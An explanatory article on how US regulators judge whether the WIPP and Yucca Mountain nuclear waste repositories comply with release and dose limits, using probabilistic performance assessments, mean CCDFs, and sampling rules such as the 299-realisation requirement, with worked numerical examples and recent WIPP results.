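# Judging compliance from probability distributions: the US rules for WIPP and Yucca Mountain, and AI risk thresholds

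## What does a repository assessment produce that can be compared with a limit?

A geological repository is a set of rooms or tunnels in deep, stable rock where a government permanently disposes of radioactive waste. Some of that waste stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, so regulators cannot enforce a safety limit in the usual way, by taking measurements at the site boundary. They have to judge compliance from a computer forecast, long before anything could leak.

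The legal limits are specific numbers, such as a radiation dose of 15 millirem a year. (The millirem, or mrem, is the US unit of dose. One hundred millirem equal one millisievert, the international unit, and an American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) A forecast covering 10,000 or a million years gives a range of possible outcomes, most of them tiny and a few perhaps over the limit. Regulators therefore have to choose which feature of that range to compare with the limit. US regulators made slightly different choices for WIPP and Yucca Mountain.

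### WIPP and Yucca Mountain

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), near Carlsbad, New Mexico, is the only underground repository for nuclear waste in the United States. It takes transuranic waste, which is material contaminated with elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. The waste comes mostly from making nuclear weapons, and much of it is gloves, lab coats and tools. The Department of Energy (DOE) puts it in rooms cut out of a thick bed of salt, 2,150 feet underground according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2022). Salt creeps under pressure, so the rooms should slowly close around the waste. EPA first certified that the plant meets its disposal rules in 1998, and Congress requires it to decide again every five years. Shipments continue. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reported the 15,000th in December. It also reported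 that New Mexico is moving to revoke the plant's state hazardous waste permit, which is separate from EPA's certification.

DOE proposed Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a repository for spent fuel from power reactors and for high-level waste, the intensely radioactive residue of reprocessing such fuel, but it never became one. Congress called for a deep repository in 1982 and in 1987 confined DOE's site studies to this one mountain. DOE applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence on 3 June 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*, 2020). The Obama administration then suspended the work, and Congress refused the first Trump administration's requests for money to revive it three years in a row. The mountain is still the only candidate site authorised by law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The present administration would prefer states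 to volunteer, and *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a bill to bar the site permanently. The Yucca Mountain rules are still law, and unlike the WIPP rules they include a limit that applies for a million years.

### How a performance assessment works

Both sets of rules rely on performance assessment, a computer analysis that identifies what could happen to a repository, how likely it is and what would be released as a result. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) traces the WIPP framework to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what are the consequences?

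Analysts begin by listing every feature, event and process that might matter (such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake, drilling or slow corrosion). They group the entries and remove those that are too improbable or too harmless to affect the result. They combine the rest into scenarios, then screen the scenarios too. At WIPP in the early 1990s this left eight scenarios, including one in which nothing disturbs the site, and the team ran its calculations on four of the eight.

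Analysts next build models, starting with a conceptual model, which describes in words how the system behaves. For example, ground water dissolves the waste and carries it under farmland, a farmer pumps the water up to irrigate crops, and people eat the crops. Analysts turn this description into equations and the equations into computer code, simplifying at each stage. The panel that advised EPA on Yucca Mountain in 1995 thought the conceptual model was potentially the most serious source of error. In the National Academies' chapter *Assessing Compliance*, it warned that a major mistake there could invalidate the whole exercise and yet be hard or impossible to detect. Numerical errors rarely matter much, because mathematicians have good ways to check for them. The best protection the panel could offer against a wrong conceptual model was repeated independent review.

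Many of the numbers in the equations are uncertain. The WIPP models had about 50 uncertain variables in the mid-1990s. Measurement can reduce the uncertainty only so far, partly because drilling to sample the rock can damage the barrier meant to hold the waste. So analysts give each uncertain input a range of values, with a probability for each part of the range. A computer then draws one value at random from every range and runs the models with that set of values. It repeats this perhaps hundreds of times, and each run is called a realisation. EPA (2010) requires that the draws for WIPP cover the full range of every uncertain input, so DOE cannot leave out inconvenient extremes.

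The last step is to collect the results. For WIPP, the result is the total amount of radioactive material that escapes over 10,000 years, and for Yucca Mountain it is the yearly dose to one hypothetical person. DOE repeats the whole assessment as designs change and new data come in.

The 1995 panel did not expect the forecast to get steadily worse the further ahead it goes. Much of the uncertainty about a mountain comes from having to guess what the rock is like between sampled points, and that uncertainty is the same in year 100 as in year 100,000. Uncertainty about how long the waste canisters last may matter more in the first 10,000 years than at around 100,000 years.

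Geology cannot supply some of the inputs to a repository assessment, such as how often people will drill for oil in southern New Mexico in the year 7000. For WIPP, EPA told DOE to assume that drilling would continue at the rate seen in the surrounding region, the Delaware Basin, over the 100 years before the application. For Yucca Mountain, DOE has to assume that someone looking for water drills a single borehole through a decayed waste package, and it assesses that case separately from everything else. The National Research Council said that one could devise drilling scenarios that would make any repository pass or any repository fail.

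### Chance and ignorance

An assessment mixes two kinds of uncertainty, and it is worth pulling them apart early.

Chance (aleatory) uncertainty is uncertainty about which events will happen. Even with an agreed drilling rate, nobody knows whether, when or how often a drill will pierce a WIPP waste room. Research done now cannot resolve this uncertainty.

Knowledge uncertainty (epistemic) concerns quantities that are fixed but poorly known. An example is the solubility of plutonium in the brine at WIPP, which determines how much plutonium any brine flowing up a borehole could carry. Solubility has one correct value for a given brine, but analysts do not know it, so they use a range. Better laboratory work would narrow the range.

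The calculation treats uncertainty about future events and uncertainty about the site's properties alike, which is convenient but can mislead. Suppose an assessment gives a 10 percent probability of a large release. The analysts may understand the site very well and find that one possible future in ten includes an unlucky borehole. Or they may think there is a 10 percent chance that their solubility estimate is badly wrong, in which case a large release is nearly certain. Another year of experiments could completely change the probability in the second case but would not change it in the first.

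### One set of results, several verdicts

Suppose ten realisations of some imaginary repository give these doses, in mrem a year, each as likely as the others:

1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 64, 180

The mean is the arithmetic average. The ten doses add up to 300, so the mean is 30. The median is the value with half the results on each side, here 7, halfway between 6 and 8. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the results falls, so the median is also the 50th percentile. The 90th percentile is between 64 and 180. Statisticians have conventions for choosing a value in that range, but these add no information. More realisations would add information, and EPA's WIPP rules set a minimum number.

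Now hold the results against a limit of 15 mrem, and then against one of 100:

| Summary | Value (mrem/yr) | Limit of 15 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | passes | passes |
| Mean | 30 | fails | passes |
| 90th percentile | between 64 and 180 | fails | cannot tell |
| Largest result | 180 | fails | fails |

Every row describes the same repository. With a limit of 15, it complies comfortably when judged by the median but is at twice the limit when judged by the mean.

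Most of the gap between the mean and the median comes from one result, the dose of 180 mrem, which contributes 18 of the mean's 30 mrem. Without it, the mean of the other nine is 13.3, which passes, while the median falls only from 7 to 6. If that dose were 180,000 instead, the mean would rise to about 18,000 and the median would stay at 7. The mean reflects how large the highest doses are, which the median does not, but it can depend heavily on a single run and therefore on whatever unusual combination of inputs produced it.

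There is a principled reason to prefer the mean if the limit is meant to limit risk. If harm rises in proportion to dose, a person facing these ten equally likely doses has the same overall chance of harm as a person certain to get a dose of 30. The 1995 panel similarly defined risk as the expected value, or mean, of the distribution of health effects.

A regulator can also refuse to boil the results down to a single number and look at the whole spread, using a complementary cumulative distribution function, or CCDF. This is a curve giving, for each size of outcome, the probability that the outcome is larger than that. For equally likely results the recipe is short:

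CCDF(x) = (number of results larger than x) ÷ (number of results)

In the example, six of the ten doses are larger than 5, so the curve stands at 0.6 there. It stands at 0.3 at a dose of 15, at 0.1 at a dose of 100, and at zero from 180 onwards. Plotted, it is a staircase going down to the right. (The ordinary cumulative distribution gives the probability of a result no larger than x, and this curve is its complement, one minus that. The area under it equals the mean, 30.)

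On such a curve, a limit is a point that the curve must pass below. The ten results meet a limit of "less than one chance in five of exceeding 100 mrem", since only one of them is larger than 100. They would fail a limit of "less than one chance in ten", because exactly one in ten exceeds 100. EPA's release test for WIPP uses two such points, one for moderate releases and one for large ones.

CCDFs can also separate the effects of chance and ignorance. In a WIPP assessment, the computer holds one sampled set of inputs fixed, such as solubility and permeability, and calculates the probabilities of larger and larger releases given all the ways the drilling might go. This gives one curve, whose slope comes from chance. Another set of inputs gives another curve, and the distance between the curves comes from ignorance about the inputs. EPA calls all the curves that the possible inputs could generate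 the "population of CCDFs", according to the definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations. Averaging the exceedance probabilities of all the curves at each release size gives the mean CCDF.

### The rules and who enforces them

The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), with EPA's regulations in title 40 and the NRC's in title 10. EPA wrote the limits for both sites. EPA also judges whether WIPP complies, under a second set of rules on how DOE must demonstrate compliance, while the NRC judges whether Yucca Mountain complies. The Yucca Mountain limits are in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), as EPA amended them in 2008.

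| | WIPP | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 40 CFR 191 (EPA) | 40 CFR 197 (EPA) |
| Rules for showing compliance | 40 CFR 194 (EPA) | 10 CFR 63 (NRC) |
| Who decides | EPA, every five years | NRC, on a licence application |
| Main quantity | Total release of radioactive material | Yearly dose to one hypothetical person |
| Period | 10,000 years | Up to 1 million years |
| Main limit | Less than 1 chance in 10 of exceeding the permitted quantities, and less than 1 in 1,000 of exceeding ten times as much | 15 mrem a year for 10,000 years, then 100 mrem a year |
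| Result compared with the limit | Mean CCDF | Arithmetic mean of the projected doses |

The "permitted quantities" for WIPP depend on the substance and on how much waste the repository holds. For plutonium, the permitted quantity is 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for every million curies of long-lived transuranic waste in the repository. To combine the substances, analysts divide each release by its limit and add the fractions. The sum is called the normalised release, and a value of 1 is exactly at the limit.

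Forecasting total release doesn't require guesses about where people will live in 8,000 years, what they will grow, or where they will get their water. A release limit also counts every escaped curie the same, whether or not anyone is likely to be exposed to it. The National Research Council pointed out that a likely route out of WIPP, a rock layer called the Culebra Dolomite, holds water too salty to drink, and the release limit makes no allowance for this. A dose depends on what people eat and drink, so EPA had to define a hypothetical person for Yucca Mountain. This "reasonably maximally exposed individual" lives above the most contaminated ground water, eats like a present-day resident of nearby Amargosa Valley, and drinks two litres of well water a day. DOE must hold society and technology constant for the million years it assesses, but it must vary the geology and the climate.

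WIPP also has a dose limit of 15 mrem a year, which applies only if nobody drills into the repository and no unlikely natural event disturbs it. Under eCFR's *Results of compliance assessments*, DOE must show with 95 percent statistical confidence that both the mean and the median of the estimated doses meet the limit. For Yucca Mountain, according to an NRC notice in the Federal Register, EPA once proposed using only the median for the period after 10,000 years. It later settled on the mean for the whole million years.

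### How sure the regulator has to be

For WIPP, EPA addresses how far a regulator must trust the calculation in section 191.13(b), which FindLaw's *Containment requirements* gives in full. DOE does not have to provide complete assurance. EPA writes that proof of a disposal system's future performance "is not to be had" in the sense the word has for shorter spans of time. EPA instead requires DOE to show a reasonable expectation, based on the record before the agency, that the repository will comply.

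Reasonable expectation concerns whether the record gives good enough grounds for believing the calculated figure, and it leaves the limit of one chance in ten unchanged. The Yucca Mountain version includes two requirements for DOE. It may not leave out an important input merely because it is hard to quantify, and it has to work with the full range of defensible situations and values, not only the extreme ones. The second requirement matters because a forecast made up entirely of worst cases, though it may seem cautious, does not estimate the mean, so a regulator learns little by comparing it with a limit on the mean.

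Chan Robles' *Technical Criteria*, a copy of part of the NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain (10 CFR 63), uses "reasonable assurance" for the decades of operation before the tunnels close and "reasonable expectation" for the period afterwards. For the later period, the NRC may also weigh factors that no probability curve captures, such as how many different kinds of barrier separate the waste from the water.

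The WIPP rules require DOE to show at least 95 percent statistical confidence that the mean of the CCDFs meets the release limits, according to FindLaw's *Results of performance assessments*. That figure covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. Running the models more times gives a firmer estimate of the mean, but it doesn't help if the models leave out a pathway through the rock. EPA has to judge from the rest of the record whether the models are any good.

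In August 2025, EPA wrote to DOE about DOE's plan for replacement waste panels, the blocks of underground rooms at WIPP (EPA 2025). After EPA made its own adjustments to the assessment, the total mean normalised releases were still below the limits, and EPA had found no other concern that would put the plant out of compliance. It therefore declared a reasonable expectation that WIPP will comply.

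## How does the WIPP rule turn thousands of possible futures into a pass or a fail?

WIPP's two-point release limit is in section 191.13(a) of EPA's disposal rule, which FindLaw reproduces. If R is the normalised release over 10,000 years, from all significant processes and events, and P means "the probability that", the test is:

P(R > 1) < 0.1

P(R > 10) < 0.001

A release counts only if the material reaches what EPA calls the accessible environment. This covers the air, the land surface, rivers and oceans, and any rock or ground water outside a "controlled area" around the waste. In the preamble to the original rule, published in the Federal Register (1985), EPA limited the controlled area to 100 square kilometres and to a distance of 5 kilometres from the waste. Plutonium that seeps out of a waste room but stays in the rock inside that boundary adds nothing to R, while plutonium that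 a drill brings to the surface directly above the room counts in full.

EPA picked 10,000 years because it was long enough to tell good sites from poor ones and short enough that major geological changes were unlikely. Some commenters wanted a few hundred years, and others wanted up to 500,000. EPA answered that those who wanted longer periods had not suggested an effective way to deal with the much greater uncertainty.

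### Putting different substances on one scale

In symbols, with Q for the curies of each substance that escape over the whole period and L for that substance's limit, the normalised release is:

R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + Q₃/L₃ + …

The limits come from Table 1 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 191*, and Note 6 to the table gives the formula. The main entries are:

| Substance | Limit (curies per unit of waste) |
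|---|---|
| Thorium-230 or -232 | 10 |
| Plutonium, americium, uranium, neptunium-237, radium-226, carbon-14, iodine-129 | 100 |
| Strontium-90, caesium-135 or -137, tin-126 | 1,000 |
| Technetium-99 | 10,000 |

For spent fuel, a "unit of waste" is the fuel made from 1,000 metric tons of heavy metal, which is mostly uranium. For transuranic waste like WIPP's, it is one million curies of alpha-emitting transuranic substances with half-lives over 20 years. (The half-life is the time in which half of a substance decays.) A repository with three million such curies gets three times the limits in the table.

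Suppose this three-million-curie repository releases 150 curies of plutonium, 60 of americium and 6 of thorium. Its limits are 300, 300 and 30 curies, so R = 150/300 + 60/300 + 6/30 = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. The 6 curies of thorium add as much to R as the 60 of americium because thorium's limit is a tenth of americium's.

Because the limits are proportional to the amount of waste, the rule in effect restricts the share of the waste that may escape. For plutonium, the limit is 100 curies per million curies of waste, so R reaches 1 when about a ten-thousandth of the original inventory has escaped.

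The limits also depend on when DOE counts the curies, since the waste decays. EPA first proposed to count what would be left 100 years after disposal, then settled on the amount present at disposal. A repository with two million curies of long-lived plutonium and two million of plutonium-238, whose half-life is about 88 years, would have four units of waste at disposal and a plutonium limit of 400 curies. If DOE instead counted what was left a century later, there would be just under three units and the limit would be about 290 curies. A plutonium release of 350 curies would meet the first limit but exceed the second.

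Public commenters were divided on the date, and some members of an advisory committee wanted a later one so that the limits would reflect the lasting hazard. EPA explained its decision in *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), reasoning that Appendix A already leaves out substances with half-lives under 20 years and that the original rule relied on this exclusion to keep short-lived material from inflating the limits.

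### Where the release limits come from

EPA derived the release limits in Table 1 from a maximum number of deaths. According to the Federal Register, it wanted disposal of the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel to cause no more than 1,000 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years. For each substance, it estimated how many curies, if released, would cause 1,000 deaths. It divided that figure by 100 to get the allowance for 1,000 metric tons, so each entry in the table corresponds to about ten deaths. It then rounded every figure to the nearest power of ten because the estimates were rough.

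R is therefore an approximate measure of deaths. For the waste from 100,000 metric tons of fuel, an R of 1 corresponds to about 1,000 deaths and an R of 0.5 to about 500. Rounding alone can make the estimate for any one substance wrong by a factor of about three.

EPA gave two reasons for choosing 1,000. First, repositories could meet the target, since EPA's models of several designs projected between about ten deaths and a little over a hundred. Second, EPA compared the target with the harm from leaving the uranium in the ground, where ground water slowly carries radioactive material out of the ore. It estimated that the unmined ore needed to make the same fuel would cause between 10 and 100,000 deaths over 10,000 years. EPA described 1,000 as no more than the midpoint of that range, which is true only in powers of ten, since the ordinary midpoint is about 50,000.

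Some commenters objected that natural risks are not automatically acceptable, since people sometimes clean up natural radioactivity, and that a repository could move the risk from one place to another. A subcommittee of EPA's Science Advisory Board thought the target was far stricter than the risks society accepts elsewhere and recommended relaxing it by at least a factor of ten. EPA kept the target but warned that the deaths were a speculative calculation for comparing risks, not a forecast, and that the target set no precedent for other kinds of waste. If repositories had looked less capable, EPA might have chosen a very different number.

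EPA did these calculations for waste from power reactors. It generally did not assess defence waste in the same way, because plans for that waste were not yet settled. The calculations are linked to WIPP by the rule that treats a million curies of transuranic waste as one unit. By the same arithmetic, an R of 1 at a repository with three million curies corresponds to about 30 deaths over 10,000 years.

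### Why one chance in ten and one in a thousand

EPA chose the two probabilities by considering which kinds of event each would cover, not by calculating them from the target of 1,000 deaths.

EPA meant the limit at R = 1 to cover everything with a probability above 0.1 over the 10,000 years. This includes slow leakage that analysts expect even without a disruption, and fairly likely disruptions, which EPA assumed would mostly be people accidentally drilling into the site. The limit at R = 10 covers releases with a probability down to 0.001, which EPA expected to come from the more likely natural disruptions, such as movement on a fault or the collapse of rock into a cavity that water has dissolved in salt. It allowed larger releases from these events because even these are very unlikely. It made the range from 0.1 to 0.001 wide because it expected estimates of their likelihood to be poor.

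The rule sets no limit on releases with a probability below 0.001. EPA gave the example of a new volcano outside any known volcanic area, and saw no public health benefit in trying to regulate the consequences of such an unlikely event.

The 1982 proposal had used probabilities ten times smaller, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The NRC objected to using numbers, arguing that the probabilities might be too uncertain to determine whether a repository complied, and suggested verbal categories instead. Most commenters preferred numbers. The Science Advisory Board's subcommittee also strongly supported them, but asked for much less restrictive values. EPA kept the numbers and raised both tenfold, citing the difficulty of estimating how often faults move. It also added the paragraph stating that DOE does not have to provide complete assurance.

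The target of 1,000 deaths is thus neither a maximum nor an expected value. A repository with a 9 percent chance of an R of 9 and no chance of a larger release would comply. If it held the waste from 100,000 metric tons of fuel, that release would mean about 9,000 deaths on EPA's scale.

### One set of inputs, many futures, one curve

Each CCDF comes from one fixed set of site properties and a large number of simulated futures.

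EPA's 1996 rule specifies much of what can happen in these futures. Drilling happens at random times and places, at the region's historical rate, and DOE separately analyses each resource that people drill for. DOE may not assume that a drilling crew notices the waste and stops. Each borehole affects the site for the rest of the 10,000 years, so DOE has to calculate the effects of later boreholes on a site that earlier ones have already changed.

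EPA found that mines had covered about 1 percent of the Delaware Basin over the previous 100 years, so it gave each future century a 1 in 100 chance of mining in the controlled area. In a simulated future, mining happens at most once and removes all the known deposits at that time. The chance of no mining in 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so about 63 percent of the simulated futures include a mine.

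For each future, the computer adds up everything that escapes in 10,000 years and calculates R. EPA (1995), in the proposed version of the rule, described how to turn the results into a curve: rank the outcomes from the largest release down, and keep a running total of their probabilities. Here is a made-up repository with only five kinds of future:

| Kind of future | Probability | R | Running total |
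|---|---|---|---|
| Several boreholes hit waste and brine | 0.0004 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| Two boreholes hit waste | 0.0040 | 6 | 0.0044 |
| One borehole hits highly radioactive waste | 0.0600 | 1.5 | 0.0644 |
| One borehole hits ordinary waste | 0.3000 | 0.2 | 0.3644 |
| Nothing hits the waste | 0.6356 | 0 | 1.0000 |

Only the top row has an R above 10, so P(R > 10) is 0.0004. The top three rows have an R above 1, so P(R > 1) is 0.0644. Both are below their limits. A real assessment has thousands of simulated futures, all equally likely, and P(R > 1) is the share of them with R above 1.

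Because the limit applies to the running total, DOE cannot ignore all events with less than one chance in 1,000. Suppose three unrelated events could each produce an R of 20, each with a probability of 0.0004. Each probability is below 0.001, but together they come to 0.0012 and the repository fails. EPA therefore required DOE to consider events with at least one chance in 10,000 over the whole period.

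### Unknown properties give a family of curves

Each new set of site properties gives another curve. If the plutonium is more soluble, for example, the same boreholes bring up more of it, so R rises in many of the futures and the whole curve moves up.

Mining involves both kinds of uncertainty. Its timing is a matter of chance, so it differs from future to future within one curve. Its effect on the rock above the repository is uncertain because knowledge is limited. EPA's review of the evidence suggested that mining could make the rock up to 1,000 times better at carrying water, or hardly change it. DOE may therefore treat the effect as an uncertain input that ranges from no change to a thousandfold increase and differs from curve to curve.

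Section 194.34, which FindLaw also reproduces, sets out in six paragraphs, (a) to (f), what DOE must do with the results:

- (a) DOE must assemble them into CCDFs.
- (b) DOE must develop and document a probability distribution for every uncertain property of the disposal system.
- (c) It must draw its values at random from across the entire range of those distributions.
- (d) It must generate enough curves to meet a statistical standard, which works out at 299.
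- (e) It must display the full range of curves.
- (f) It must show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that the mean of all the possible curves meets the two limits.

EPA allows DOE one shortcut under (c), which is to hold a property constant if it has little effect on the result and the chosen value is conservative enough.

EPA included the display requirement in (e) so that it could see every curve, count how many break the limits, and learn under what conditions the repository might fail. The requirement does not decide whether WIPP passes. A repository can pass with some curves over the limits, as long as the mean is under them. EPA had accepted this in 1985, when it wrote that not every projection needs to comply.

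### Why DOE needs at least 299 curves

If DOE ran its models only ten times, it could easily miss the unfavourable combinations of inputs. Paragraph (d) is meant to prevent this by requiring enough curves that, at releases of 1 and 10, the highest curve DOE generates has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all the curves it could have generated.

The rule specifies two release sizes because the curves can cross. One set of inputs may give frequent modest releases and another rare, much larger ones, so the curve that is highest at R = 1 may not be highest at R = 10.

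The required number follows from a short calculation. At R = 1, take the value that 99 percent of all possible curves do not exceed. A curve drawn at random has a probability of 0.99 of not exceeding it. If DOE draws n curves independently, the probability that none of them exceeds it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.99ⁿ. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and this must reach 0.95:

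1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07

Since n has to be a whole number, the minimum is 299. With 298 curves the probability is 94.996 percent, just short, and with 299 it is 95.05 percent. With 100 curves it would be 63 percent. EPA's estimate in 1995 was "several hundred realizations".

The calculation works for any distribution of curves, so DOE does not need to know the distribution in advance, but the draws must be independent. The highest curve could still be barely above the 99th percentile while some possible curves are far higher.

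### The mean decides the result

Suppose that an assessment has produced only three curves, all equally likely, and that at R = 1 they give these probabilities of exceeding the limit:

| | P(R > 1) |
|---|---|
| Curve A | 0.02 |
| Curve B | 0.05 |
| Curve C | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.14 |

The limit is 0.1. The median probability is 0.05, half the limit, so the repository would pass if the rule used the median. But Section 194.34 uses the mean, which is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.35) ÷ 3 = 0.14, so the repository does not comply.

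The mean has a direct interpretation here. Someone who doesn't know which curve is right, and thinks all three equally likely, should put the chance of exceeding the limit at 14 percent. In general, for n equally likely curves:

P(R > x) = [P₁(R > x) + P₂(R > x) + … + Pₙ(R > x)] ÷ n

where P₁ is the probability according to the first curve, and so on. The median of 0.05 is the probability of exceeding the limit if curve B happens to be the true one. Section 191.13 limits the likelihood of a release, and the mean is that likelihood once ignorance about the site is taken into account.

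The mean can be under the limit even when one of the three curves is well over it. If curve C stood at 0.22, more than twice the limit, the mean would be just under 0.097 and the repository would pass. The mean can also be more lenient than the median. Curves at 0.001, 0.11 and 0.12 have a mean of 0.077, which passes, and a median of 0.11, which fails.

EPA compared three options in its 1995 proposal and chose the mean because every curve, from the best to the worst, influences it. EPA thought this wise because nobody can know which curve describes what will happen. It considered the median less suitable because the median would discount the curves with large releases, including those that break the limits.

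The third option was a percentile. EPA rejected the 50th and anything below it because they gave too little confidence that the public would be protected. Above the 50th, EPA thought any particular number would be extremely difficult to justify. The same section contains the numbers 95 and 99, but these set how thoroughly DOE must sample. EPA defended the 95 as a common statistical convention, whereas a percentile used as the test itself would decide how much risk is acceptable.

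EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. The first would require both the mean and the median to pass. The second would test a single curve for compliance instead of a family of curves. DOE would produce this curve by varying the unknown properties and the chance events together. EPA thought this would remove the need to choose between mean and median, but would make it hard to see which inputs shaped the curve.

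Using a single curve amounts to using the mean. Mixing all the inputs and futures together and counting the results above 1 gives the same probability as averaging the separate curves, apart from sampling error. In its non-binding 1985 guidance, *Appendix C to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations, EPA assumed that analysts could combine the uncertainties into a single curve, and that a repository would comply if that curve met the limits. The 1996 rule gives the same result but keeps the separate curves visible.

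### What EPA told commenters in 1996

The final rule kept the mean. EPA's preamble describes the test but adds no new argument for it, and refers readers to the 1995 proposal for sections that had not changed. Its replies to commenters are mostly about what goes into the curves.

The proposed rule left out mining, but EPA added it after commenters pointed out that there is potash near the repository. The proposal also kept the assumed rate of deep drilling between 25 and 62.5 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, whatever the records showed. After many commenters objected, EPA removed both limits and told DOE to use the actual record. It also lengthened that record from 50 years to 100, because drilling had peaked in the most recent 50 and a longer record would include periods with less drilling.

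Commenters also wanted DOE to model oil companies injecting water to force out more oil, or disposing of brine underground. EPA required DOE to include the effects of wells and injection that already exist or are likely soon under existing leases. It did not make DOE assume that such techniques would continue for the full 10,000 years, because it expected no single resource to last that long.

These decisions affect the verdict because the mean is only as reliable as the curves it averages. A higher drilling rate puts more boreholes into every simulated future, which affects all the curves.

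### What 95 percent confidence means

DOE can generate only a limited number of curves, so the mean it calculates is an estimate of the mean of all possible curves. Another random sample would give a slightly different result. Paragraph (f) requires DOE to allow for this variation. EPA suggested generating a completely new set of the same size and checking whether the two means agree.

The usual statistical method adds a margin to the calculated mean:

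upper bound = mean + 1.645 × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the curves are spread at the release in question, and n is the number of curves. Suppose that 300 curves have a mean P(R > 1) of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The margin is 0.011 and the upper bound is 0.101, so DOE has not shown compliance with 95 percent confidence, although the mean is below 0.1. If DOE ran 1,200 curves and got the same mean and spread, the margin would halve and the upper bound would be 0.096, so the repository would pass without any new information about the site.

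Sampling error is a bigger problem at R = 10, because the limit there is so small. If 299 of 300 curves give no chance of exceeding 10 and one gives a chance of 0.3, that one curve makes the mean 0.3 ÷ 300 = 0.001, which fails because the rule requires less than 0.001. If such curves make up one in 300 of all the possible curves, a fresh sample of 300 would contain none of them more than a third of the time, and its mean would be zero. The formula above is unreliable in such a case, because it assumes that no single curve dominates the average. At R = 1, the mean must be below 0.1, so at least 30 of the 300 curves would have to give some chance of exceeding 1 to cause a failure, even if each of those gave a chance of 100%.

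The 95 percent covers only sampling error, so it is not the probability that WIPP will keep its waste in. It is also not the share of curves that comply. In the example with 1,200 curves, far more than 5 percent could be over the limit.

EPA relies on other requirements to catch mistakes in the models. According to the 1996 preamble, scientists did not agree on the right models for some natural processes at WIPP, such as how salt dissolves. DOE must describe any plausible alternative model that it seriously considered and explain why it did not use that model. Independent experts must review the conceptual models. EPA also said in 1995 that it would not base a finding of reasonable expectation of compliance on a statistical estimate alone.

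### The dose test checks the median as well

WIPP's separate dose limit of 15 mrem a year doesn't cover drilling or unlikely natural events, so DOE doesn't have to simulate thousands of futures for each set of inputs. Each set gives one estimated dose, for a person living where the dose would be highest, so the result is a list of doses instead of a family of curves. DOE makes similar estimates for underground sources of drinking water.

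Much of section 194.55 (eCFR) follows the release rule. DOE must sample at random from the full range of each input and display all the estimates. The highest estimate must again have at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the 99th percentile, so DOE again needs at least 299 estimates. Unlike the release rule, section 194.55 requires the median to pass as well as the mean.

Requiring both the mean and the median dose to meet the limit amounts to testing the higher of the two. Appendix C suggested this in 1985 as one way of choosing a "best estimate" of the dose. The mean is usually higher, because a few large doses pull it up. But suppose five equally likely doses are 2, 3, 16, 17 and 18 mrem a year. The mean is 11.2, which is under the 15 mrem limit. The median is 16, so WIPP would fail the dose test. It would pass if the dose test used only the mean, as the release test does.

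## How close to its limits has WIPP come, and what moves the result?

WIPP has met both release limits by a wide margin in every assessment that EPA has ruled on. In the 2019 application, which led to the latest recertification, DOE's mean releases were 7 to 8 percent of the limits. EPA disputed several of DOE's inputs. In 2025 it substituted its own in an analysis of a slightly larger repository, and the releases came to 26 percent of one limit and 20 percent of the other.

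DOE filed its first application in October 1996. EPA had DOE rerun the assessment with some inputs changed, found that the plant still complied, and certified it in May 1998. It has recertified the plant four times since, in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022, according to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*.

### The calculated releases

The rule limits the probabilities of releases above 1 and 10, but DOE and EPA publish the releases at which the mean CCDF falls to the two probability limits, 0.1 and 0.001. The release at 0.1 must be below 1, and the release at 0.001 must be below 10. This is the same test because the curve never rises. If the chance of exceeding 0.07 is one in ten, the chance of exceeding 1 cannot be more than one in ten.

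EPA (2025) compared several assessments in its technical review of DOE's request for two replacement panels:

| Assessment | Panels | Mean release at 0.1 (limit 1) | Upper 95% bound | Mean release at 0.001 (limit 10) | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2019 application | 10 | 0.0685 | 0.0753 | 0.7505 | 0.9595 |
| DOE, 2021 trial of a larger layout | 19 | 0.0564 | 0.0665 | 0.4540 | 0.5970 |
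| EPA, 2022 rerun of the 2019 application | 10 | 0.1669 | – | 1.766 | – |
| DOE, 2025 analysis for the new panels | 12 | 0.0610 | 0.0680 | 0.5436 | 0.6691 |
| EPA, 2025 rerun of that analysis | 12 | 0.2588 | below 1 | 1.967 | below 10 |

EPA's review gives no figures for the upper bounds of its own runs, but it plots the upper bound for 2025, which is below both limits.

These are small quantities. For plutonium, a normalised release of 0.0685 is about seven millionths of the original inventory.

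None of the 300 curves in DOE's 12-panel analysis crossed either limit, so with DOE's inputs WIPP would have passed whether judged by the mean, the median or the highest curve.

### Drill cuttings at one point, brine at the other

If nobody ever drills into the repository, DOE's models project no release at all. If someone does, waste can get out in four ways, which EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the notice of its latest recertification, describes:

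- Cuttings and cavings are pieces of waste that the drill cuts, or that fall into the hole from its sides, and that come up to the surface.
- Spallings are solid waste that high pressure forces into the hole. This happens only above 8 megapascals, about 80 times the pressure of the atmosphere.
- In a direct brine release, contaminated brine flows up the hole for hours or days. It also needs a pressure above 8 megapascals, and enough brine in the rooms.
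- In a Culebra release, brine rises through the hole into the Culebra Dolomite above the repository and then flows sideways to the site boundary.

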